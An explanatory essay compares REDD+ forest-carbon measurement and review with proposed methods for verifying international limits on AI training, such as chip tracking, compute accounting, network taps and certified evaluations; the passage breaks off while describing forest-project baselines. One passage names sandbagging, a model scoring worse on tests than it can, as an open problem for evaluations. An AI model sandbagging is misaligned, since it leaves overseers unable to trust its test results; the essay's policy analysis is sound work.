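# What forest carbon monitoring shows about verifying international agreements on AI

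## How was REDD+ supposed to measure, report and verify?

REDD+ is a framework under the United Nations climate treaty through which developing countries can receive money for protecting their forests. The letters stand for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. The plus sign covers three more activities: conserving the carbon that forests hold, managing forests sustainably, and adding to forest carbon, for instance by letting logged land grow back. About half the dry weight of wood is carbon, and when people clear a forest for pasture and burn the debris, most of that carbon enters the air as carbon dioxide (CO2). Degradation is a slower loss, through selective logging, fire or fuelwood cutting, that leaves the land forested but holding less carbon.

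Donors that pay for results under REDD+ are paying to keep forest that would otherwise have been cleared. Satellites can show how much forest a country lost last year, but people can only estimate how much it would have lost without the scheme, which is called the counterfactual. A government or company records this estimate as a yearly level of deforestation or emissions, called the baseline. The claimed result is the baseline minus the actual loss. Measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) are the steps by which someone produces this claim, discloses it, and has someone else check it.

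### Why the Kyoto Protocol credited new trees and not old ones

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the emissions of rich countries but let them meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries, through the Clean Development Mechanism. Forest projects could earn these credits only by planting trees, not by protecting existing forests. This rule is in decision 16/CMP.1, the protocol's land-use rules, reprinted in the *Guide for REDD-plus negotiators* (2011) by FIELD, a London-based environmental law foundation. The same decision limited a rich country's use of forest credits to one per cent of its base-year emissions for each year of the first commitment period.

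Governments had fought in 2000 and 2001 over whether to credit avoided deforestation, and the objections have outlasted the Kyoto Protocol. One concerned additionality, meaning whether a result would have occurred without the scheme. An owner who never meant to clear a forest could claim payment for leaving it alone, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. Another was leakage. A logging company that loses access to one valley can move to the next, so a project can report a saving when total emissions have not fallen. Developing countries had no national limits under Kyoto, so no national account would have recorded the loss in the second valley. A third was reversal, the later loss of a result that has already been counted, as when a credited forest burns. Critics also doubted that anyone could measure tropical forest carbon well enough, and feared that a large supply of cheap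 credits would let rich countries put off cutting their use of fossil fuels.

Tree planting shares some of these problems. Planted forests can burn too, so negotiators gave planting credits an expiry date. But the baseline for planting is easy to set, since a bare field would most likely have stayed bare. For a standing forest, the baseline is a forecast of how fast people would have cut it down.

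Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica reopened the matter in 2005. With the support of other countries, they proposed a new agenda item on deforestation at the Montreal conference of the parties, the yearly meeting of members of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Two years later, in Bali, the parties encouraged pilot activities and attached a page of guidance. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Decision booklet REDD+* (2016) contains the texts of this and every later decision. The Bali guidance already included several features of the eventual system. Countries were to estimate reductions against historical emissions, "taking into account national circumstances". A pilot covering part of a country was to count as a step towards a national account, and its organisers were to check whether clearing had simply moved elsewhere. The parties encouraged independent expert review but did not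 require it.

National accounting deals with part of the leakage problem, because it still counts logging that moves from one province to another, but it misses logging that moves to another country.

The parties then added detail meeting by meeting. In Copenhagen in 2009 they asked for monitoring systems that combine satellite data with measurements on the ground. In Cancún in 2010 they listed the five eligible activities and four things each country should have: a national strategy, a reference level (the national version of a baseline), a forest monitoring system, and a system for reporting on safeguards. The safeguards include the rights of indigenous peoples, the protection of natural forest, "actions to address the risks of reversals", and actions to reduce displacement, which is the UN term for leakage. On reversals and displacement, countries are asked only to promote and support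 such actions and to report on how they do so.

The Warsaw Framework, a package of seven decisions from the 2013 conference, completed the rulebook. It settled how experts would examine reference levels and reports of results, what those reports had to contain, and where the secretariat would publish it all. It also confirmed that a country could obtain results-based payments only after it had all four Cancún elements in place and its results had been fully measured, reported and verified. It left open the price of a tonne and who would pay, though the parties noted that finance could come from public or private, bilateral or multilateral sources. They could add further verification rules if they ever connected REDD+ to a carbon market.

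### Two tracks under one name

Private forest projects began before countries agreed the UN rules at Warsaw. A company or charity could choose a tract of threatened forest, forecast the emissions from its destruction using a method approved by a certifying body, and protect it. It could then sell the difference between forecast and actual emissions as carbon credits of one tonne each to firms wanting to offset their own emissions. The largest certifier is Verra, a non-profit organisation in Washington that runs the Verified Carbon Standard. The project developer draws up the forecast, known as the baseline, and an auditor checks the paperwork against Verra's rules. Developers also call these projects REDD+, which has caused much confusion. The UN-REDD Programme's *Towards a common understanding of REDD+ under the UNFCCC* (2016), a guide from the UN agencies that help countries take part,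 warns that actors in the voluntary carbon market follow an approach "not necessarily aligned" with the UN decisions.

The Coalition for Rainforest Nations, an association of rainforest-country governments, argued in *REDD+ under Article 5.2 and Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement* that voluntary projects have no methodological or legal connection to the UN system. The coalition has an interest in this, since it wants buyers to pay governments for national results instead of paying project developers. But it is right on the law, and UN experts don't review Verra projects, nor do Verra auditors review national reference levels. This matters when reading the evidence, because most of the well-known findings of over-crediting (issuing more credits than the real reduction justifies) concern private projects.

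A private forest project may be in a country that is reporting on the same trees, and two sellers can then claim the same tonne of carbon. The body that supervises the Paris Agreement's new carbon market, under Article 6.4, addressed this problem in October 2024. According to the UNFCCC's *REDD+ Newsletter* (2025), private and regional forest activities can enter that market only if the host country has included them in its national strategy and its reference level.

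Some funds that pay governments add their own, stricter rules to the UN ones. The most useful example for judging data quality is the Carbon Fund of the World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility. It pays for jurisdictional REDD+, which credits a whole country, state or province instead of a single project, and sends auditors to verify the results.

### The country track, step by step

A country starts by building a national forest monitoring system, which has to supply two kinds of data. Activity data are the number of hectares of forest turned into something else. Emission factors are the carbon released per hectare, which field crews estimate by measuring trees in sample plots. The forest-carbon researcher Till Neeff (2021), in *What is the risk of overestimating emission reductions from forests*, examined the methods of 18 countries with Carbon Fund programmes. About a third measured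 area by counting pixels on satellite-based maps. Most of the others had analysts inspect a sample of points on images and scaled up from those. Few had laser or radar measurements of carbon, and some had national inventories with hundreds or thousands of field plots.

The country then uses past data to construct its reference level, in tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year (a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect). The parties agreed in 2011 that this figure would be the benchmark for judging each country's performance, but they gave governments considerable freedom in setting it. A country may adjust the figure for national circumstances, a phrase the parties never defined. It may use its own definition of forest, with an explanation if it uses a different one elsewhere. It may begin with part of its territory as an interim measure, and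 may leave out a carbon pool, such as soil, or an activity, such as degradation, if it gives reasons and the omission is not significant. Submitting a reference level is voluntary. In its latest submission, Nigeria originally proposed 58,403,033 tonnes a year, based on deforestation and degradation in 2017–2021, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level* (2026).

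Two forestry experts, one from a developed and one from a developing country, carry out a technical assessment of each proposed level. They come from a UN roster, serve in a personal capacity, and may be neither nationals of the country under assessment nor paid by it. They meet once a year in Bonn; the UNFCCC (2026) secretariat scheduled the latest session for 23–27 March 2026. The experts compare the level with the country's national greenhouse gas inventory, look at how the country used historical data, and check whether an outsider could reconstruct the figure from the information supplied. Under the Warsaw rules, the final report is due 28 weeks after the session, or 32 if the country revises its figure, but it can take much longer. For example, the secretariat published the reports on Dominica's and Guatemala's 2022 levels in 2024.

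Once a country has an assessed reference level, it measures its emissions again for a later period and reports the difference in a technical annex to its regular climate report. That report used to be the biennial update report and, under the Paris Agreement, is now the biennial transparency report. The annex has to contain the result in tonnes a year, a demonstration that the methods match those behind the reference level, and enough information to reconstruct the result. Matching the methods is a sensible safeguard, because a country that measured past emissions with a low-resolution satellite and later emissions with a high-resolution one could make a reduction appear or disappear just by changing instruments.

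The last step is a technical analysis of the annex by the team that reviews the whole climate report. If the country seeking payment asks, the team includes two forestry experts, again one from each group of countries. The team checks whether the data are transparent, consistent and complete, and whether the results are accurate "to the extent possible". The secretariat publishes the team's report and, once the other required elements are also in place, enters the tonnes on a public website called the Lima Information Hub.

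### What the reviewers can and cannot do

The experts can raise issues before the Bonn session and for one week after it, and the country has eight weeks to reply. They can suggest technical changes, and the country may revise its figure in response. They can also list areas for improvement in a public report, which includes the country's answers. Publishing these weaknesses gives a government that cares about its reputation with donors an incentive to address them, and countries do change their numbers.

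The two Warsaw decisions on review, 13/CP.19 and 14/CP.19, contain no procedure for rejecting a submission. If a government keeps a figure that the experts doubt, the process still ends in a report containing an "assessed" reference level. "Assessed" means that experts examined the figure, though it is easy to misread as approval. There is no penalty for a bad number, and the experts have no right to choose a patch of forest and visit it. Since 2024 experts have done some analyses of results in the country itself, including in Guyana and Panama, but those visits are part of the scheduled review of the national climate report.

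A country may build assumptions about its future policies into its reference level, for example a plan to open new land to farming, which would raise expected deforestation. Assessors check whether the reference level includes such assumptions, but they must "refrain from making any judgment on domestic policies" that went into it. They therefore have the least freedom to question the part of the reference level that most resembles a forecast, which leaves room for reference levels that flatter a country's results.

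When the experts analyse results, the country has to give them clarifications only "to the extent possible", in line with its circumstances and capabilities. Once the tonnes appear on the Lima hub, the entry "does not create any rights or obligations for any Party", so nobody has to pay for them. Any real sanction therefore has to come from the payer, who can refuse to pay or pay for fewer tonnes. The UNFCCC's *REDD+ MRV Guidance & e-Learning Course* (2026), a presentation by the secretariat, gives the example of the REDD Early Movers programme of KfW, the German development bank, which starts from the UN-assessed level and then may deduct for uncertainty or hold back a reversal buffer, a share of the results that goes unpaid as insurance against later losses.

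This design was deliberate. The secretariat still describes the reviews as "non-intrusive" and facilitative, and counts training national experts among their main purposes. Governments that regard their forests as a sovereign matter might not have joined a stricter system. Neeff reports that earlier research found the UN assessments less effective than audit-style reviews at ensuring sound data and methods, and that many countries report the uncertainty of their figures partially or not at all. The Coalition for Rainforest Nations dismisses the charge of weak MRV as spurious and points to the consensus of more than 190 parties behind the rules, but consensus among the states under review is poor evidence that the review is strict. *From reference levels to results reporting*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 2017, provides a better defence. It records that in many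 countries the process led governments to publish forest data internationally in this much detail for the first time. Outsiders can rework those data even where the official experts cannot overrule the government's figures.

### A worked example, and how far to trust it

Suppose a country lost an average of 100,000 hectares of forest a year during its reference period. Each cleared hectare held 160 tonnes of carbon as forest and holds 10 as pasture, so clearing it releases 150 tonnes. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a CO2 molecule has a mass of 44, so 150 tonnes of carbon become 150 × 44/12 = 550 tonnes of CO2. In a later year the country loses 70,000 hectares.

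| | Reference period, yearly average | Later year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest lost (hectares) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| CO2 released per hectare (tonnes) | 550 | 550 | |
| Emissions (million tonnes of CO2) | 55.0 | 38.5 | 16.5 |

The country reports a reduction of 16.5 million tonnes, or 30 per cent of its reference level.

Both inputs have errors. Neeff found that the Carbon Fund countries mostly reported uncertainties below 20 per cent for the area of forest lost, and of 5 to 15 per cent for average carbon density. These percentages are the distance from the estimate to either end of a 90 per cent confidence interval. They are close to a best case, because the prospect of money gave these countries a reason to take care, they had technical help, and reviewers checked their numbers in detail. Even so, forest loss is hard to measure, because small farmers clear plots that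 are too small to show clearly in medium-resolution satellite images, and there is no clear point at which shrubby pasture becomes young forest. Most estimates of emissions from forest degradation had higher uncertainties, of 40 to 60 per cent.

Suppose the invented country's uncertainty is 16 per cent for area and 12 per cent for carbon density. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so its emissions in either period are uncertain by 20 per cent. This is within the 10 to 30 per cent that Neeff reports for historical emissions in more than half of the countries.

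The percentage uncertainty is much larger for the reduction, because the reduction is a small difference between two large numbers. An error of 16 per cent is 16,000 hectares on 100,000 and 11,200 hectares on 70,000. Combined in the same way, these give an error of about 19,500 hectares on a difference of 30,000, or 65 per cent. The carbon density adds little, because the country uses the same figure for both periods and any mistake in it shifts both totals in the same direction. The total uncertainty of the reduction is about 66 per cent, or 10.9 million tonnes on 16.5 million, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 6 million or as high as 27 million. Neeff's scenario, also with a 30 per cent cut and 20 per cent uncertainty in emissions, gives 64 per cent; he assumes a slightly stronger correlation between the errors of the two periods.

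Smaller cuts are much harder to detect. If the country had brought its losses down only to 90,000 hectares, the error in the difference would be about 21,500 hectares, more than twice the reduction of 10,000. Nobody could tell from such data whether an honest government had achieved a modest reduction or none.

A payer can respond to uncertainty by paying for fewer tonnes than a country reports. For a result that is 60 per cent uncertain, Neeff calculates that a cut of 19.1 per cent brings the risk of overpaying down to 30 per cent. By the same method, the invented country would be paid for about 13 million of its 16.5 million tonnes. Verra's standard also calls for deductions when uncertainty passes a threshold. A payer that funds many countries needs discounts less, because random errors partly cancel. In Neeff's illustration, ten similar programmes that each have a one-in-three chance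 of overstating their results have about a 7 per cent chance of overstating their combined result.

Adding more countries to the portfolio reduces only random errors. It does not help if most governments choose methods or reference periods that bias their estimates in the same direction. The confidence intervals also don't cover uncertainty about the counterfactual. Suppose the price of beef had fallen and the country would have cleared only 80,000 hectares without the scheme. The scheme would then have saved 10,000 hectares, or 5.5 million tonnes, and the reported 16.5 million would be three times the true figure even if every satellite image and tree measurement were perfect.

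### Where the country track stands in 2026

By April 2026, 67 countries had submitted reference levels, according to the UNFCCC secretariat, up from 25 in early 2017 by FAO's count. Only 24 of them had also submitted results. Thirty-five countries had filed a national strategy and 33 a summary of their safeguards. A country needs both documents before it can receive payment. The 19 countries on the Lima hub at the start of 2025 had reported reductions totalling 11.63 billion tonnes of CO2, and each country had measured its reductions against a reference level it had proposed itself. The UNFCCC's *REDD+ Web Platform* lists 4 January 2027 as the next deadline for submitting reference levels.

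In May 2026 representatives of 58 REDD+ countries met donors and other organisations in Nairobi. The UNFCCC's *Summary notes of the REDD+ Global Summit 2026* (2026) record participants' view that payers now expect fuller evidence on uncertainty, and that different funds impose different requirements and timetables. Participants also said that data sets within a single country can use different definitions of forest or different baselines, which damages the credibility of all of them. Many countries, they said, have the basic systems but are struggling to produce results that someone will buy.

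REDD+ offers lessons for any agreement that depends on verification, as an agreement between states to limit the computing power or training of advanced AI models would. Its members are sovereign and joined by choice. Each reports on activity inside its own borders, has a financial reason to report good results, and can limit what outsiders see. The quantity that matters is partly invisible. Negotiators had to decide who would produce the numbers, who would check them, and what would happen if the checkers disagreed. More than a decade of submissions, reviews and disputed payments shows how those choices worked out. The incentives differ in one large respect, because REDD+ pays countries for what they do beyond a baseline, while a limit on AI would ask states to give something up.

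## What would states have to verify in an agreement on AI?

No states have a verified agreement to limit AI. The methods for checking one come from research proposals, small pilots and older treaties, and nobody has yet tried them on a government with a reason to cheat.

Most proposals concern compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. In a training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to process text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Running the finished model is called inference, and most AI chips can do both training and inference. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers.

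A compute threshold is a number of FLOP or chips above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Regulators like to target compute because chips are physical. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that states can control chips more easily than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. But the number of operations used in training (FLOP) is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and because algorithms keep improving, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out that even firm proof that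 a training run stayed under a threshold would not show that the threshold was sensible.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed they reach in practice (the utilisation) and the time they run. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, close to the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 in this kind of work. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume utilisation is 40 per cent.

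10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run is about three times the European threshold and less than a third of the old American one.

Inspectors can count the chips, and manufacturers publish their speeds. The utilisation and the number of days are in the operator's records, but an outsider without those records can still calculate the most computation the chips could have done. At full speed, these chips would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁶, a chip count alone would therefore show that the site had stayed below the cap over any 90-day period, provided it was not working with other sites. Under a cap of 10²⁵, the count would establish very little, because the same chips would pass the cap in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Inspectors would then need to know what the chips had been doing.

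### Declaring chips and data centres

The simplest promise a government could make is to declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how others could check this. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install security cameras to show that none left. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, adds checks for tampering and compares the visits to those under START, the nuclear treaties that let American and Russian inspectors into each other's bases. Inspectors could start almost immediately with current technology, if governments let them in.

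Inspectors who visit only declared sites cannot find chips that a government left off its list. To find those, they would have to record how many chips each factory made, follow the sales, subtract the chips that owners had scrapped, and compare the result with what they found in data centres. Suppose factory records implied that a country had a million chips and inspectors found 960,000. The gap is only 4 per cent, but the missing 40,000 chips would be enough for four training runs like the one above.

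Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, which makes production easier to monitor. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and several small ones may be able to train a model together. Satellite images could help, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement.

This plan works only if there are few chip makers and they cooperate. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls help by concentrating chips in fewer countries. The controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence while it tried to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,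 Bessent says* (2026). Even so, a US–China agreement would need inspectors or records in Chinese chip plants as well as in those that supply Nvidia.

Chips could also report their own location. Several servers around the world would each send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and timings from several servers narrow down the area. Inspectors would need no access to the building and would learn only roughly where the chip was. However, the chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and current chips do not protect their keys well enough to stop a well-resourced state from faking the replies.

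### Limiting training runs

Under a cap on training, a company declares a run and shows that it stayed below the limit. A ban on large runs is harder to verify because the company has to prove a negative, that none of its chips took part in any large run.

One approach is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job its chips do, inspectors check a sample of the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. The 10,000 chips above provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm how more than 68 per cent of the chip-hours were used, too few remain for that run. An operator who used the chips more efficiently would need fewer hours, so careful inspectors would ask to confirm a higher share.

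The task gets much harder if sites can work together. Ten such sites have 216 million chip-hours, and a run of 6.9 million would use only 3.2 per cent of them. Inspectors would have to account for nearly 97 per cent of the chip-hours to rule out such a run, and an error of 5 per cent in the total would be larger than the run itself. Forest monitors have the same problem when they try to detect a small reduction as the difference between two large totals. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, and conclude that the rules would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart also think that monitoring may have to extend to fairly small sites.

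Inspectors could check an entry in the register by re-running part of the job and comparing the results. They would need the model's code, weights and data, which companies and militaries want to keep secret. Before an inspection, the operator can give inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from these files that doesn't reveal their contents. If the operator later supplies altered files, they won't match the string. The re-run would take place in a data centre that both sides had built, inspected and secured, so that neither could read the other's files. Scher and Thiergart call this mutually trusted infrastructure a tall order.

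MIRI's newer design tries to avoid the need for the shared building. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that engineers could quickly fit to existing data centres. Network taps would copy the traffic between chips to provide a record of what the chips did. The inspected and inspecting countries would each bring a computer they trusted, re-run the declared work on it, and compare the results under controlled conditions. Cankaya presents the working paper partly as a way to find out where researchers disagree.

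Engineers have begun to build parts of such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines taps and re-running on a single rack of H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the equipment, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. Amodo makes this hardware, so it would gain from demand for it. Its pilot is also small, since a rack holds a few dozen chips and a serious agreement would cover hundreds of thousands.

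Inspectors might learn enough about how chips are being used without seeing any code. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly at high speed, while answering users' questions requires far less traffic. Inspectors could use meters outside the machines to record power use and network activity, then compare the readings with the patterns of known jobs. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a state trying to disguise its activity, unless inspectors had temporary access to the code to learn what undisguised work looked like.

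Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text of questions and answers but not the updates that chips have to share during a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the wiring, but no access to code. The idea is attractive because it makes violations difficult instead of detecting them afterwards. It assumes that danger comes mainly from pre-training, the long first stage of building a model. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover later training stages and inference too.

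The most precise evidence would come from the chips. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets them process data without showing it to the machine's owner and prove which program they ran. Harack and colleagues think that governments could use this feature fairly soon for an important part of the world's AI compute. Adding new monitoring functions would be much slower, because manufacturers would have to design them and the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total. China would also have to believe that an American chip had no hidden functions, but the known ways of examining a finished chip's full structure destroy the chip.

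### Testing models before release

States could also agree to bar companies from releasing a powerful model until it has passed certain tests, for example on whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Baker and colleagues use such a rule as their main example.

A certified evaluation would begin when training ends. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to the finished weights, then loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The inspecting country supplies the test questions. The weights and questions stay secret, and only the score leaves the environment. When the developer releases the model, inspectors check it against the commitment to make sure that nobody tested a weaker version instead.

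Simple versions of this may be available soon, though MIRI doubts that existing chips could withstand a determined state. The tests themselves are a bigger worry, because even a perfectly secure evaluation only shows how the model did on the questions evaluators thought to ask. MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could, among the open problems. Forest assessments have a similar limit, since UN experts can confirm that a country calculated its reference level consistently but can't confirm the forecast it contains.

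### Slowing the pace of development

A promise to slow down is the hardest of the proposed commitments to define, because there is no agreed unit for the speed of AI progress. Governments would have to turn it into rules about something they can check. MIRI's proposed treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this by limiting training. The United States and China would lead a group of states that would cap the size of training runs, using FLOP thresholds and tracked chips, and restrict dangerous research. People would keep access to current, safe AI applications.

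Amodo gives examples of narrower claims that the parties to a deal on pacing might check. An operator might have to prove that certain chips only do inference, that a model helping with its internal AI research has passed agreed tests, or that a training run uses agreed code and data. These are all claims about particular machines, so the methods above could in principle check them. Checking them would not show whether the deal slowed progress, because that depends on how quickly developers would have advanced anyway.

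The ban on dangerous research would be even harder to verify. A few people with a modest number of chips can test a new algorithm. Baker and colleagues analyze only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

### What people can reveal

Every large training project needs staff who know what it is doing. A whistleblower programme would give them a confidential way to report a violation, protection against retaliation and perhaps a reward. Inspectors could also interview engineers separately and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. Intelligence agencies would keep watching other states without their permission, using their own methods, which diplomats call national technical means.

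Researchers disagree about how much verification can rely on whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart think these methods are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call them simple and well precedented but consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement rest on them alone. The sceptics have the better case when a government runs the secret project, since it can choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talks. Whistleblowers look much more promising when a private company is hiding something from its own government.

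### Which methods work now

The table brings together the judgements of Scher and Thiergart, Harack and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues, with the 2026 pilots added.

| Method | State of readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | Usable almost at once | Needs access to data centres; misses undeclared sites |
| Tracking chip production | Possible now with makers' cooperation | Smuggling, and chips sold before tracking began |
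| Chips that report their location | Research | Weak protection against tampering |
| Network taps and re-running jobs | Pilots on a small scale | Needs equipment that both sides trust |
| Power and network meters | Research | A state may be able to disguise its activity |
| Limits on links between chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Needs inspection and constant monitoring |
| Security features inside chips | Some already on sale | Probably not secure against a state |
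| Certified evaluations | Simple versions close | Tests may miss what matters |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Unclear how often they would work |
| National intelligence | In use now | Rarely shows what a computation was for |

The reports give different impressions of how close verification is. Harack and colleagues write that states could verify many AI agreements today, but these are promises to share knowledge, share chips or pool resources. They rate rules on data-centre computation, which include every limit on training, as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Equipment outside the chips could be ready sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips, but they say the vast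 majority of the methods they review still need years of research. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, expect hardware-based methods to be open to circumvention until there is substantial progress.

So a training limit that began this year would have to rely on inspectors, chip records, insiders and spies. The three reports agree on this, but they are less independent than they look. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI auditing, worked on both the Oxford report and Baker's.

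Baker and colleagues would combine six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Someone hiding a violation would have to defeat all of them. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it one time in eight. Layers that share a weakness give much less protection. For example, one loyal and well-briefed team could deceive interviewers and produce no whistleblowers.

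Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose trade secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the monitoring. They suggest limiting verification to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Until 2026, the most notable understanding between the United States and China on AI concerned nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from the American laboratory Sandia, suggests starting wider military talks from the two countries' November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*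 (2026).

Pressure for verification tools also came from inside the industry. In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement with 1,171 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies could be close to automating AI research and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies, and that it does not call for a halt. The signatories want the option of slowing down. If they are right about how soon AI research will be automated, a five-year programme to make limits verifiable may finish too late.

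The US and China held their first dialogue on AI under the current US administration in September, as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both sides announced further talks, which the White House named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. On 17 November, with the next round due that month, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

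An incident channel can be valuable in a crisis, but it verifies nothing. Each government decides for itself what to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to set basic safety rules. But their public positions were far apart, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that by the end of the month neither side had explained how this would work.

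This promise would be hard to check. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and only to a limited extent after five years of serious effort. The weapons move around, and no military wants a rival to inspect them. The same five years of work could make a limit on training in data centres verifiable, but the two governments have not announced such a limit.

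On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that runs dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and American researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They sort verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and treat the three as complementary. They say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

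### Lessons from arms control

Researchers on AI verification draw lessons mainly from nuclear and chemical arms control. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which was possible partly because of new ways to verify missiles. Amodo cites Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests from a distance, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In these cases scientists developed verification methods before politicians settled the terms, and better methods widened the range of treaties politicians could accept. This is the main argument for funding AI verification now, when no treaty is in sight.

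Inspectors for the chemical weapons ban visit civilian factories that handle chemicals with both lawful and military uses. Data centres pose a similar problem for an AI agreement, because they can use the same chips for permitted and forbidden work.

The comparison with missiles is weaker for the quantity that inspectors have to measure. A missile treaty can limit the number of missiles, which inspectors can count. A FLOP cap limits a total that builds up over weeks or months, so inspectors need to know how heavily the chips were used as well as how many there are. That makes the total more like the emissions figure in a forest country's report. Chips should be easier to count than hectares, because they come from a few factories and carry serial numbers. But outsiders can't check the utilisation of those chips, or the carbon in a hectare of forest, without measurements from inside the country.

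## Why did forest projects claim far more than they saved?

A private forest project's income depends on its baseline, and in the first generation of projects the developers set their own. Researchers have since compared those baselines with what happened in similar forests that had no project. Most of the projects slowed deforestation, but the 44 in the latest synthesis together claimed almost eleven times as much as they achieved.

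### How a developer set a baseline

A project's own history was little help in forecasting how much forest would be lost without it. Verra required the land to be fully forested when the project began, so almost none of it had been cleared. The developer instead chose a larger reference area that was supposed to face the same pressures, with similar roads, soils, settlements and laws. It used satellite images to measure how much forest that area had lost, usually over about ten years, and projected the loss forward. This forecast, called the baseline, then normally stayed fixed for ten years. Verra issued credits only after an auditor had checked how much forest was still standing, but the auditor compared that amount with the old forecast.

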